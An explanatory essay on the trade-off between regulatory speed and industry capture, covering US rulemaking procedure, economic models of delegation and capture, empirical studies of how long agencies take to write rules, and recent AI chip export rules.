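# Regulatory speed and capture risk in fast-moving technical fields

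## What are regulatory speed and regulatory capture, and why might they conflict?

Legislatures usually set the aims for regulating banks, telephone networks or medicines by statute and leave the detailed rules to an expert agency, partly because the agency knows the field and partly because they expect it to act faster than they can. Critics argue that an agency close enough to an industry to understand it tends to end up siding with it. Scholars call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that consistently serves the regulated industry's interests at the expense of the public interest.

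If both camps are right, governments face a trade-off between speed and independence. The question has become a practical one for artificial intelligence, where capabilities advance faster than evidence about their effects, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues point out in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). But "speed" and "capture" each have several meanings, and the trade-off differs depending on which ones a writer has in mind.

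### From statute to binding rule

Much of the research concerns the United States. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the procedure there. Congress first gives an agency the power to make rules on some subject, which is called delegated rulemaking. A valid rule made under that power binds the public and the courts just as a statute does.

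The agency then drafts a rule. If the draft is "significant", the agency must send it, with a cost-benefit analysis, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. This White House office checks the draft against the president's policies and gathers other agencies' views. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) lists the criteria for significance, which include a likely economic effect of at least $100 million and "novel legal or policy issues". A first serious rule on AI would almost certainly qualify.

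The agency then goes through notice and comment, a process set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes its draft, the public usually gets 30 to 90 days to comment, and the agency must consider the comments and answer them when it publishes the final rule. With some exceptions, the rule can't take effect until at least 30 days later. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. A court can also order an agency to act if the agency has delayed unreasonably.

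The fixed waiting periods total about two to four months. The rest of the time goes into drafting, analysis, government review and writing answers to comments that will hold up in court. Agencies don't decide by counting comments, and the influence of comments is hard to trace. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend, while keeping control of the policy.

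### Four kinds of speed

People who call an agency fast or slow may be referring to any of four kinds of speed. The most familiar is how quickly the agency turns a statute into a new binding rule.

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule as to create one. Even so, agencies revise their rules much more often than legislatures revise statutes, according to *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which cites 2017 work by Wagner and colleagues. Where the technology changes every few months, how quickly an agency can revise a rule may matter more than how quickly it can write the first version.

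When a company applies to sell a drug, or a bank applies for a licence, the agency judges the applicant by an existing standard, without notice and comment. A decision on whether a company may release an AI model would work the same way. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) treats such approvals as a problem of when to stop studying a product. More study brings more information about its dangers, but the firm and the patients who want it have to wait.

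An agency may issue a final rule at once when notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", as in an emergency. An interim final rule, for example, takes effect before the agency receives public comment.

An agency can be good at one of these and bad at another. It might approve drugs in months under rules that nobody has updated for twenty years. The claim that agencies outpace legislatures is mostly about writing and revising rules, since no legislature could vote on every new drug.

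### Stigler's theory

Suspicion of regulators is about as old as federal regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be "to take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it contains only a prediction, by an observer who may have had an interest in the matter.

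The economist George Stigler set out a theory of how industries use regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). The state has the power to coerce, which private firms lack, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its products, and fix prices. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer barriers against rivals to cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. The leading example was oil import quotas, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well.

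Most voters had little reason to fight the quotas, because $5 billion spread over some 200 million Americans was about $25 each, less than it would have cost them to learn about the quotas and organise against them. The oil companies were few and had billions at stake. Voters also choose representatives only every few years, and on all issues at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore gains ten organised opponents, and cannot win office on the votes of people who only mildly dislike those favours. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers (ProMarket, 2021). From this he concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry".

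Stigler's evidence was suggestive but uneven. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the trains. The number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail haul and road quality together accounted for half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks across 48 states, but only a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks across 46. A second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, which Stigler conceded were "not robust".

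Carpenter and Moss observe that both tests mostly concern laws passed by state legislatures, and only to a lesser extent agency decisions. Stigler's logic applies to politicians at least as much as to officials, so a legislature does not avoid the risk of capture by writing the rules itself instead of leaving them to an agency.

In a chapter on the influence of Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises a less absolute version of Stigler's theory that the economist Sam Peltzman has since offered. Rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favour big firms, because big firms bear the costs of compliance more easily. For example, the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but also led many small banks to leave the business.

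### How industries gain influence

In Stigler's account, firms capture regulators through money and political support. They contribute to campaigns and lobby, and the politicians they help then write the statute or pressure the agency. Threats can have a similar effect, since an official who fears a lawsuit or a political attack may back off without receiving anything.

Capture can also happen less visibly, through officials' careers. The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, in either direction. An official who hopes for a job at a bank has a reason to be lenient with banks. Researchers have to measure whether officials act on that reason, because the movement alone does not show it.

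Information dependence, a regulator's reliance on the firms it regulates for the facts it needs, bears most directly on technical fields. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who work largely for the dominant companies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), described a cruder variant in which participants send an agency more material than it can process. Neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter it, so the safest course for each participant is to send too much.

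Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. So, contrary to a common assumption, businesses were not swamping the agencies with references. But citation counts leave out what a company tells officials in a meeting and the test results that only the company holds. Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments *alone* offer little sign of information capture.

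The last route to capture is a shared outlook. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic account, in which some groups win because they organise better, with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry brings regulators to think as it does. According to ProMarket, James Kwak, a legal scholar who has applied the idea to finance, names three mechanisms: regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially. Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that every regulatory decision has many causes, and that it is hard to find data on, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

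### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily, and they set a stricter standard. Under it, anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in terms that could be proved wrong. They should also show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

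Every part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture is hard to prove. To identify the public interest, Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers could look to the statutes Congress has passed, but this helps only where Congress has been clear. Intent is even harder to prove. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline business, allowed no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Carpenter and Moss call it probably the closest thing to a fully proven American case, yet even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture. It is arguably too narrow for someone designing an agency, since officials who drift towards the industry's view without anyone planning it can do the public the same harm.

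Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a wholly new law and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. If a safety rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public as drafted and lobbying cuts that to $60 million, the capture is weak. If the rule instead ends up costing the public a net $10 million, the capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. Weak capture justifies repairing an agency but not abolishing it.

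By this standard, a decision that pleases the industry is weak evidence of capture. Stigler advised researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, but the economist Roger Noll objected that nearly every regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners is bound to find some. The agency may have sided with the industry because the industry was right, because the industry's interests and the public's coincided on that point, or by mistake.

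Carpenter's 2004 paper shows mathematically how a neutral agency could still favour large firms. The agency watches a drug's trial results over time, and the harm it has observed by time *t* is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true rate of harm, σ is the noisiness of the trials, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance *t*. A simple estimate of μ is X(t)/t, whose variance is σ²/t. Waiting therefore improves the estimate, but each extra month improves it by less. The agency approves the drug once its benefit from approval exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of waiting for more data.

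Large companies have an advantage in the model even though no company has political influence. The agency knows them from earlier applications, so it starts with less uncertainty and decides sooner, even when a company's reputation for safety is below the industry average. Large companies also tend to reach the market for a given disease first, when patients without a treatment press hardest for approval. The model doesn't measure how real agencies behave, but it shows that quick approvals for large drug companies, which several studies have found at the US Food and Drug Administration, could come from either a captured agency or an honest one.

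### Where speed and capture might meet

The supposed conflict between speed and independence rests on four separate claims, each of which could be false:

1. Delegation brings speed. Agencies would have to write and revise rules faster than legislatures do, after allowing for comment periods, White House review and lawsuits.
2. Speed needs experts. An agency without them would have to be slower, or to make more mistakes for the same pace.
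3. Experts come from industry. If universities or the agency's own training could supply enough of them, the agency could be quick without the ties.
4. Industry ties bend decisions. Officials with such ties would have to decide differently from equally knowledgeable officials without them, and in a way that harms the public.

Although the last claim is the easiest to assume, it is the hardest to test. A former industry engineer who sides with a company may do so because they understand the problem better than a colleague who disagrees.

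Captured agencies may instead be slow. A company already in the market gains when a regulator takes years to license its competitors or never issues a costly new rule. Carpenter notes that a delay a large company can absorb may cripple a start-up. Tran and colleagues suspect that the AI industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may work as a delaying tactic, and they cite the thin evidence in the industry's own comments. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and an agency can help them by doing very little.

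Delay can also hurt the industry. Stigler counted it among the costs of regulation to firms, citing a finding that federal reviews, with their delays, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 per cent more expensive than gas sold within a state. A drug company with a finished product wants a quick decision. A captured agency might therefore approve established firms' products quickly but be slow to admit their rivals or to write rules that bind the established firms. Averaging its speed across all these decisions would hide the difference.

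## When does it pay to delegate to an expert agency that may be biased?

An agency that leans towards the industry can still write better rules than a legislature that knows less or acts later. Whether it does depends on how far the agency leans and how much its knowledge and speed are worth. Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of the choice of whether to delegate. These models can't show how any real agency behaves, but they help identify which facts matter.

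### Knowledge against bias

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed one of the best-known versions in the 1990s. In their version, a legislature knows what result it wants, such as a certain level of safety, but not which rule will produce it, because that depends on technical facts. An agency knows the facts but wants a somewhat different result. The agency's bias is the gap between the two aims, and it can make the agency either more favourable to industry or stricter than the legislature would like.

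In a bare-bones form of the argument,

outcome = p + ω

where p is the rule and ω stands for the technical facts, which vary around zero with variance σ². The legislature wants an outcome of 0 and the agency wants an outcome of b. Losses grow with the square of the miss, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. If the legislature writes the rule without knowing ω, its best choice is p = 0, and its average loss is σ². If it delegates, the agency sees ω, chooses p = b − ω and gets exactly the outcome b, which costs the legislature b². Delegation therefore pays when b² is less than σ². The legislature should delegate more when it is more uncertain, and less when the agency's aims are further from its own.

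A legislature can also delegate within limits. Lefebvre and Martimort (2022), in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, describe the standard result for an agency that always wants a higher number than the legislature does: the legislature should let it choose freely up to a cap. Suppose the right limit on a pollutant is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the agency always wants it 10 higher. The best cap is 90, because the cap binds only when the right limit is above 80, and in those cases the right limit averages 90. Below that, the agency gets its way and the rule is a little lax. If the right limit is 60, for example, the agency sets 70.

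If the agency wanted 20 more than the legislature, the best cap would be 80. If it wanted 50 more, the best cap would be 50. The agency would always choose 50, so the legislature might as well write that number into the statute. The more biased the agency, the less discretion it should have, which political scientists call the ally principle.

A cap works only if the agency respects it. In *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, the political scientist Sean Gailmard considers an agency that can exceed the cap at some loss to itself. In his model, the legislature can also fund its own investigation before it delegates, which reduces the agency's advantage in knowledge.

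Legislatures differ widely in how much their laws leave open. Ireland passed a precise law against sexual harassment, for example, while Germany's was much more open to interpretation. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Deliberate Discretion?*, argue that such differences are systematic and even predictable. As the aims of legislators and officials diverge, legislators have more reason to control officials by writing detail into the statute. *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of the same book, lists conflict between a legislature's two chambers as another of the four factors that shape discretion, so a detailed statute doesn't always mean that legislators distrust the agency.

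### When the right rule keeps moving

A detailed statute can go out of date quickly. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) shows that delegation can then benefit legislators even if the agency knows nothing they don't. In the paper's model, a law passes only if both a left-leaning and a right-leaning legislator support it, much as the filibuster in the US Senate requires a supermajority. Between two periods, outside events shift the result of the existing rule to the left or the right by an amount γ, with equal probability. Everyone sees the shift and knows how to correct it, but the legislator who likes the new result blocks the correction. Because both legislators dislike uncertainty, both would have gained from a promise to correct any shift, but whichever one the shift favors has no reason to keep that promise.

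An agency with enough discretion can make the correction itself. The gridlock that stops legislators from updating the rule also stops them from overruling the agency. A legislator whose ideal result is l will prefer an agency with ideal result a to an existing rule with result s when

(a − l)² < (s − l)² + γ²/2

The legislator will therefore accept an agency whose ideal is somewhat further from their own than the existing rule is, and will accept more distance when the possible shock is larger. In Callander and Krehbiel's example, the two legislators want outcomes of 0 and 2, the existing rule gives 1.5 and the shock is 0.5. Both accept any agency whose ideal lies between 1.39 and 1.54. Halving the shock would narrow that range to between 1.47 and 1.51.

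A simple example with invented numbers shows how much bias an agency's speed can justify. Suppose the ideal rule drifts as a random walk, with each change independent of earlier ones and a variance of v a year. A body resets its rule to the ideal every T years. The squared error averages vt at t years after a reset, so it rises steadily from 0 to vT just before the next reset and averages vT/2 over the whole cycle.

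An unbiased legislature that revises its rule every L years therefore has an average squared error of vL/2. An agency that revises every A years, but always aims at a point b away from the ideal, has an average squared error of b² + vA/2. The agency does better when

b² < v(L − A)/2

If the legislature revises the rules every eight years and the agency every four, the tolerable squared bias is 2 when v = 1 and 8 when v = 4. Quadrupling the variance therefore doubles the bias the public can tolerate, from about 1.4 to about 2.8. This is the usual argument for delegating in fast-moving fields.

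But this calculation treats b as fixed, and bias may grow with the pace of change. An agency that can't keep its own knowledge up to date has to rely more on the firms for facts, and the firms can choose which facts to offer. Suppose that squared bias rises in proportion to the drift, so that b² = kv. Then v cancels out, and the agency does better only when

k < (L − A)/2

which here means k < 2. If k = 1, the agency's average squared error is 3 against the legislature's 4 when v = 1, and 12 against 16 when v = 4. If k = 3, the agency does worse at both speeds, with 5 against 4 and 20 against 16. Faster change makes both bodies' errors larger without altering which of them does better. If squared bias rises faster than v, rapid change favours the legislature. Anyone who argues that a technology moves too fast for legislatures is therefore also assuming that the regulator's bias doesn't keep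 pace with it.

The illustration favours the legislature by assuming that it finds the ideal rule as accurately as the agency does and has no bias of its own. Industries lobby legislators too, as Stigler emphasised. If the legislature misses the ideal by a random error with variance e at each reset and has a bias of c, the agency's tolerable squared bias rises to v(L − A)/2 + e + c².

Lawsuits can reduce an agency's speed advantage. A court that strikes down an agency's rule can lengthen the time between effective revisions (A), and if A grows to equal the legislature's interval (L), the advantage is gone. Wiseman and Wright (2018) argue that much of the political science on delegation has failed to account properly for court doctrine.

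### Why a regulator's silence is worth buying

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole offered an explanation for the agency's bias in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published as a journal article in 1991). They consider a monopoly, such as an electricity network, whose costs Congress pays. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and its managers can reduce costs further by working harder. Congress sees only the final cost, so an efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient, make less effort and still collect the payment meant for an inefficient firm. Economists call this gain an information rent.

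Congress relies on an agency to investigate which technology the firm has. The agency may find proof or find nothing. It can't forge proof, so it can deceive Congress only by hiding proof and reporting that it found nothing.

An inefficient firm has no rent to protect, so it has no reason to bribe anyone. But if the agency has proof that the firm is efficient, an honest report will cost the firm its whole rent, R, and the firm will pay up to R to prevent it. The firm has a reason to pay only because the agency has information that Congress lacks. If Congress could see the technology for itself, the report would change nothing.

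The bribe is rarely cash. Laffont and Tirole mostly have in mind favours, such as the prospect of a job or an industry's restraint in criticising the agency. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than that, say $(1 + λ). To keep the agency honest, Congress must reward it for reporting proof by at least

R/(1 + λ)

For example, if the firm's rent is $10 million and it has to spend $2 to give officials $1 worth of benefit, the reward must be $5 million. Taxpayers fund the reward, so Congress has a reason to reduce the rent. It does this with a contract that comes closer to reimbursing the firm's costs, which weakens the firm's incentive to cut them. An efficient firm then gains less by pretending to be inefficient. If the rent falls to $4 million, the reward need only be $2 million. But when the agency finds nothing, an inefficient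 firm makes less effort and charges higher prices than it otherwise would.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the way to guard against capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in the agency's decisions. If the public can manage without an inefficient supplier, Congress can go further and offer only a contract that an efficient firm could meet. When there are only two possible technologies, efficient and inefficient, an efficient firm then gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient, and the agency is no longer needed.

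In the main version of the model, nobody pays a bribe, because Congress has made bribery unprofitable. The threat of capture still costs the public money, through the agency's reward and the weaker contract. A researcher who applied Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof would miss this cost because there would be no captured decision to find.

Strengthening an industry's opponents doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose people living near a polluting plant want it to produce less, and Congress orders less output from an inefficient plant when it is unsure of the technology. The residents then also gain from Congress's ignorance. In the model, better organisation among residents raises an efficient firm's rent if Congress can't shut the plant down. But if the firm's task is to clean up pollution, residents want Congress to be well informed, because it will then order more cleaning.

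Reducing the stakes also reduces the agency's discretion, which Laffont and Tirole measure by how strongly decisions respond to the agency's reports. Decisions then follow the facts less closely, which weakens the main reason to delegate. This drawback matters more in fast-moving fields.

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. According to Lefebvre and Martimort, most delegation models instead treat the agency as immune to interest groups. Their own model combines the two approaches. In it, a group that draws the agency closer to its own view gets decisions it likes better. But if this also moves the agency away from Congress's view, Congress gives the agency less discretion. Policy then responds less to the facts, which hurts the group too.

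How much discretion Congress should allow depends on what the interest group and the agency each know. Groups whose views are closer to those of Congress gather relevant information, while more extreme groups stay poorly informed. Lefebvre and Martimort find that this pattern increases discretion in a broad range of circumstances, so a lobby's presence doesn't automatically justify tighter limits.

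### Where the expertise comes from

Most of these models begin with an agency that is already expert, or that learns the facts with a fixed probability. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why an official would become an expert in the first place. Mastering an agency's records, procedures and policy details takes effort, and much of that knowledge is worth little in any other job. An official who makes the effort and then loses the post, or sees the knowledge used for policies they dislike, may never get enough in return to justify it.

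Gailmard and Patty divide officials into "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about material rewards. The legislature can't tell which is which. It can reward expertise with discretion, which lets experts move policy towards their own preferences, but only zealots value that. Job security matters because officials need time to benefit from their discretion. Suppose an official considers the effort of learning the job equivalent to losing $30,000, and a zealot values influence over policy at $10,000 a year. A zealot who expects to stay for more than three years then gains by learning the job, while a slacker never does.

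In the model's stable outcomes, either nobody becomes an expert and seeks a long career in government, or only zealots do. The legislature would do best with expert slackers, who would faithfully carry out its wishes, but slackers have no reason to learn, so the civil service ideal of neutral expertise fails.

This complicates the advice to give a biased agency less discretion. In the drift example, bias and knowledge were separate, but in Gailmard and Patty's account, a legislature has to accept some bias to get a knowledgeable agency. If it cuts discretion too far in an attempt to prevent capture, officials stop learning, and an agency without its own experts could become more dependent on the firms for information.

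A zealot's bias also differs from capture. Gailmard and Patty note that people who choose to work in environmental protection or workplace safety tend to care about those subjects more than the average person does. Their bias may well be against the industry, in which case the discretion that attracts them also helps protect the agency from capture.

The argument applies only to expertise that is worth less outside government. Chemists and programmers can sell their skills elsewhere, so they have good reason to acquire them even if no agency offers them discretion. The agency's difficulty is keeping these people. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model pay and promotion in public agencies and find that the policies that attract and keep committed experts differ considerably depending on whether private employers value their expertise.

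## Do expert agencies make rules faster?

The drift example used invented figures of four years for an agency and eight for a legislature. Researchers have measured how long agencies take to produce a rule, which is part of the agency figure. The most cited attempt is probably *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules finished between January 2006 and May 2008, four each from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

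The average rule took just over four years. Averaging GAO's timelines by agency gives these figures, in years:

| Agency | Start to published draft | Draft to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| EPA | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| FDA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The rules took between eight months, for an SEC rule on online forums for shareholders, and almost 14 years, for an FDA rule on drug labelling for physicians. About 60 per cent of the total time passed before the agencies published a draft, so answering public comments can't directly account for most of it. But an agency that expects a lawsuit may well draft more slowly.

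GAO warned that its sample doesn't represent all agencies or rules, and the start dates are the agencies' own best estimates. With only four rules per agency, one unusual rule can change the average a lot. Still, the FDA and the EPA took longest, so the figures don't support the idea that scientific expertise makes an agency faster. A rule's size didn't explain much of the variation either.

The White House reviewed the other three agencies' rules, but it did not review the SEC's before an executive order of February 2025. Towns (2009), a letter from the chairman of the House oversight committee, pointed out this difference. But rules on mutual fund reporting are probably also easier to write than standards for drinking water. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found barely any meaningful link between White House review and how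 long a rule took.

Later counts come from groups with opposite politics. The consumer watchdog Public Citizen, which favours stronger regulation, studied rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports that these took 2.4 years on average, but those finished in 2015 and 2016 took 3.4 and 3.8 years. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median for significant rules at 13 months and argues that long delays are specific to certain agencies. The Medicare agency's median was just over a year, while the EPA's air office typically took two and a half years.

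Both groups find the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) extremely slow. Cato says OSHA takes an average of a decade to complete a rule after proposing it, and Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 12.5 years for the agency's costliest rules. OSHA's rule on silica dust took more than 19 years. OSHA estimates that the rule will save more than 500 lives a year, so any avoidable delay would have meant more deaths.

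None of these studies measured how long Congress takes to pass a statute. When a problem needs a new statute first, the time the agency takes to write a rule is added to the time Congress takes to legislate. Delegation can save time only afterwards, when the agency revises a rule under a power it already has.

### Did courts and procedure slow agencies down?

Many administrative lawyers believe that agencies used to be faster. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity made the standard case for this view in 1992, using the term "ossification". He argued that since the mid-1970s, Congress, the White House and above all the courts had required so much analysis in the notice-and-comment process that agencies regulated late, dropped proposals, avoided rulemaking or turned to less proper methods.

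Courts contribute to this through the "hard look" doctrine, which federal judges developed in the early 1970s. It requires an agency to explain its decision in detail, justify any departure from past policy and consider alternatives. If an agency can't tell which objection will persuade a judge, it has to prepare for all of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. It largely stopped writing safety standards and relied instead on recalling cars after defects appeared.

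Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested the theory on the Department of the Interior. They collected all 2,792 notice-and-comment proposals that the department issued from 1950 to 1990 and matched them with the final rules. If McGarity was right, then after 1975 the department should have produced fewer rules, abandoned more proposals and taken longer to finish the rest.

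The department's yearly output of rules rose by more than 50 per cent after 1976, and the share of proposals that became final rules hardly changed, from nearly 89 per cent to nearly 88. But the department took longer to finish them. Before 1976 it finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and afterwards about 40 per cent. The share finished within a year fell from about 90 per cent to 65.

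Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for ossification is mixed and fairly weak, because the department still issued many rules and most took less than a year. That is a fair answer to the claim that rulemaking had stopped. But their figures support McGarity's claim that it had slowed, although they don't establish that the courts were responsible. At the Fish and Wildlife Service, part of the increase in time came from rules under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which were a new and contentious kind of work.

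An earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Its results "largely disconfirm" ossification and suggest that procedural constraints may speed up rules at first, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. But the data begin several years after ossification supposedly set in, so they can't show what agencies would have done without it.

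Both studies measure time from the publication of an agency's proposal, but in GAO's sample, most of the time spent on a rule came before that point. The studies also can't count rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court. The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied to the 2012 study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, citing the many people with experience of particular agencies who consider the problem serious. They are probably describing the hardest rules they worked on, while the Yackees' averages include many rules that nobody contested. A rule that imposes large costs on a few wealthy companies would probably resemble OSHA's rules more than the average Interior rule.

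Agencies also speed up or delay rules for political reasons. The political scientist Rachel Potter analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017). She found that agencies hurried rules through when the political climate favoured them and stalled when it didn't, hoping it would improve, so a rule may be slow because the agency was protecting it.

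### Deadlines

Congress can set a deadline for a rule by statute. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) reports that about 8 per cent of the rulemakings in its data had a statutory deadline. Deadlines sped agencies up only modestly. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports that agencies in the same data finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after for significant actions.

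Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, found that agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and met only about half. They met nearly 80 per cent of court deadlines. One reason is that agencies face little penalty for missing a statutory deadline, because often nobody has standing to sue, whereas a judge can follow up on a court deadline. Court deadlines may also be easier to meet because judges tend to set them after the agency has already spent years on the rule.

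Deadlines have side effects. Atherley cites research linking them to weaker economic analysis and a higher risk of errors in carrying out the rule. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under deadline more often turn to interim final rules. Staff also move to the rules with dates attached, so other rules wait. (Deadlines for drug reviews, which come with industry money, are a separate case.)

In finance, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, less than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The act called for more than 400 rules, many on short deadlines, but Wu reports that agencies had written only 224 by May 2023, not all of them final. That count comes from a House committee's online "burden tracker" and may be too low if the committee stopped updating the page. Even if the count is too low, Congress acted faster than the agencies did, partly by leaving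 them the hardest decisions.

Agency officials and some legislators answered that the deadlines had been unrealistic. The chairman of the Senate banking committee said getting the rules right mattered more than meeting the deadlines. Whatever the reason for the delay, a bank gained from each year without a rule that would have constrained it, though this doesn't show that banks had captured the agencies.

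Wu proposes rewarding punctual agencies instead of punishing late ones. If an agency met its deadline, courts would review the rule less strictly, or not at all. This would suit an overworked agency that shares Congress's aims. Wu concedes that it may never suit one whose aims conflict with Congress's, which would include a captured agency. Reducing court review would make it harder for companies to delay a strict rule, but also for the public to challenge a lax one.

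### The fast tools

An interim final rule takes effect without a prior comment period. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposed rule. They often asked for comments afterwards but didn't always respond to them. By the time these comments arrive, companies have begun to comply, and the agency has less reason to change the rule.

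The US chip-access rule of November 2026 shows how quickly an interim final rule can take effect. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips' computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released the rule on 15 November. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule imposes a licence requirement on data centres that use these chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or whose parent company is there. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying US-based companies.

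Few regulators could copy this. Congress has exempted export controls from the notice-and-comment and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS didn't need to prepare for the challenges that slow down the EPA. The announcement, BIS (2026), also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS wasn't acting on its own initiative. Although the rule took effect four days after its release, it addressed a problem that had existed for about four years.

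Agencies can also quickly drop rules issued this way. An earlier interim final rule on AI chips took effect on 13 January 2025, and compliance with most of its requirements was due on 15 May, the day comments closed, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That May, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements in the rule.

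BIS made that change without writing a new rule. Guidance, which covers policy statements, published answers and promises about enforcement, skips notice and comment, so an agency can issue it as soon as officials agree on it. It doesn't bind the public as a rule does, and the agency can withdraw it just as easily. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance explaining that sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that this requirement dated from November 2023, so some exporters may have misread it for two and a half years. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but it didn't define "bona fide operators" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

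*Law Proofing the Future* argues that ossification drives agencies towards guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see or contest. A captured agency could also use this informality to favour an industry, for example by promising not to enforce a rule, without producing a record for a court to examine.

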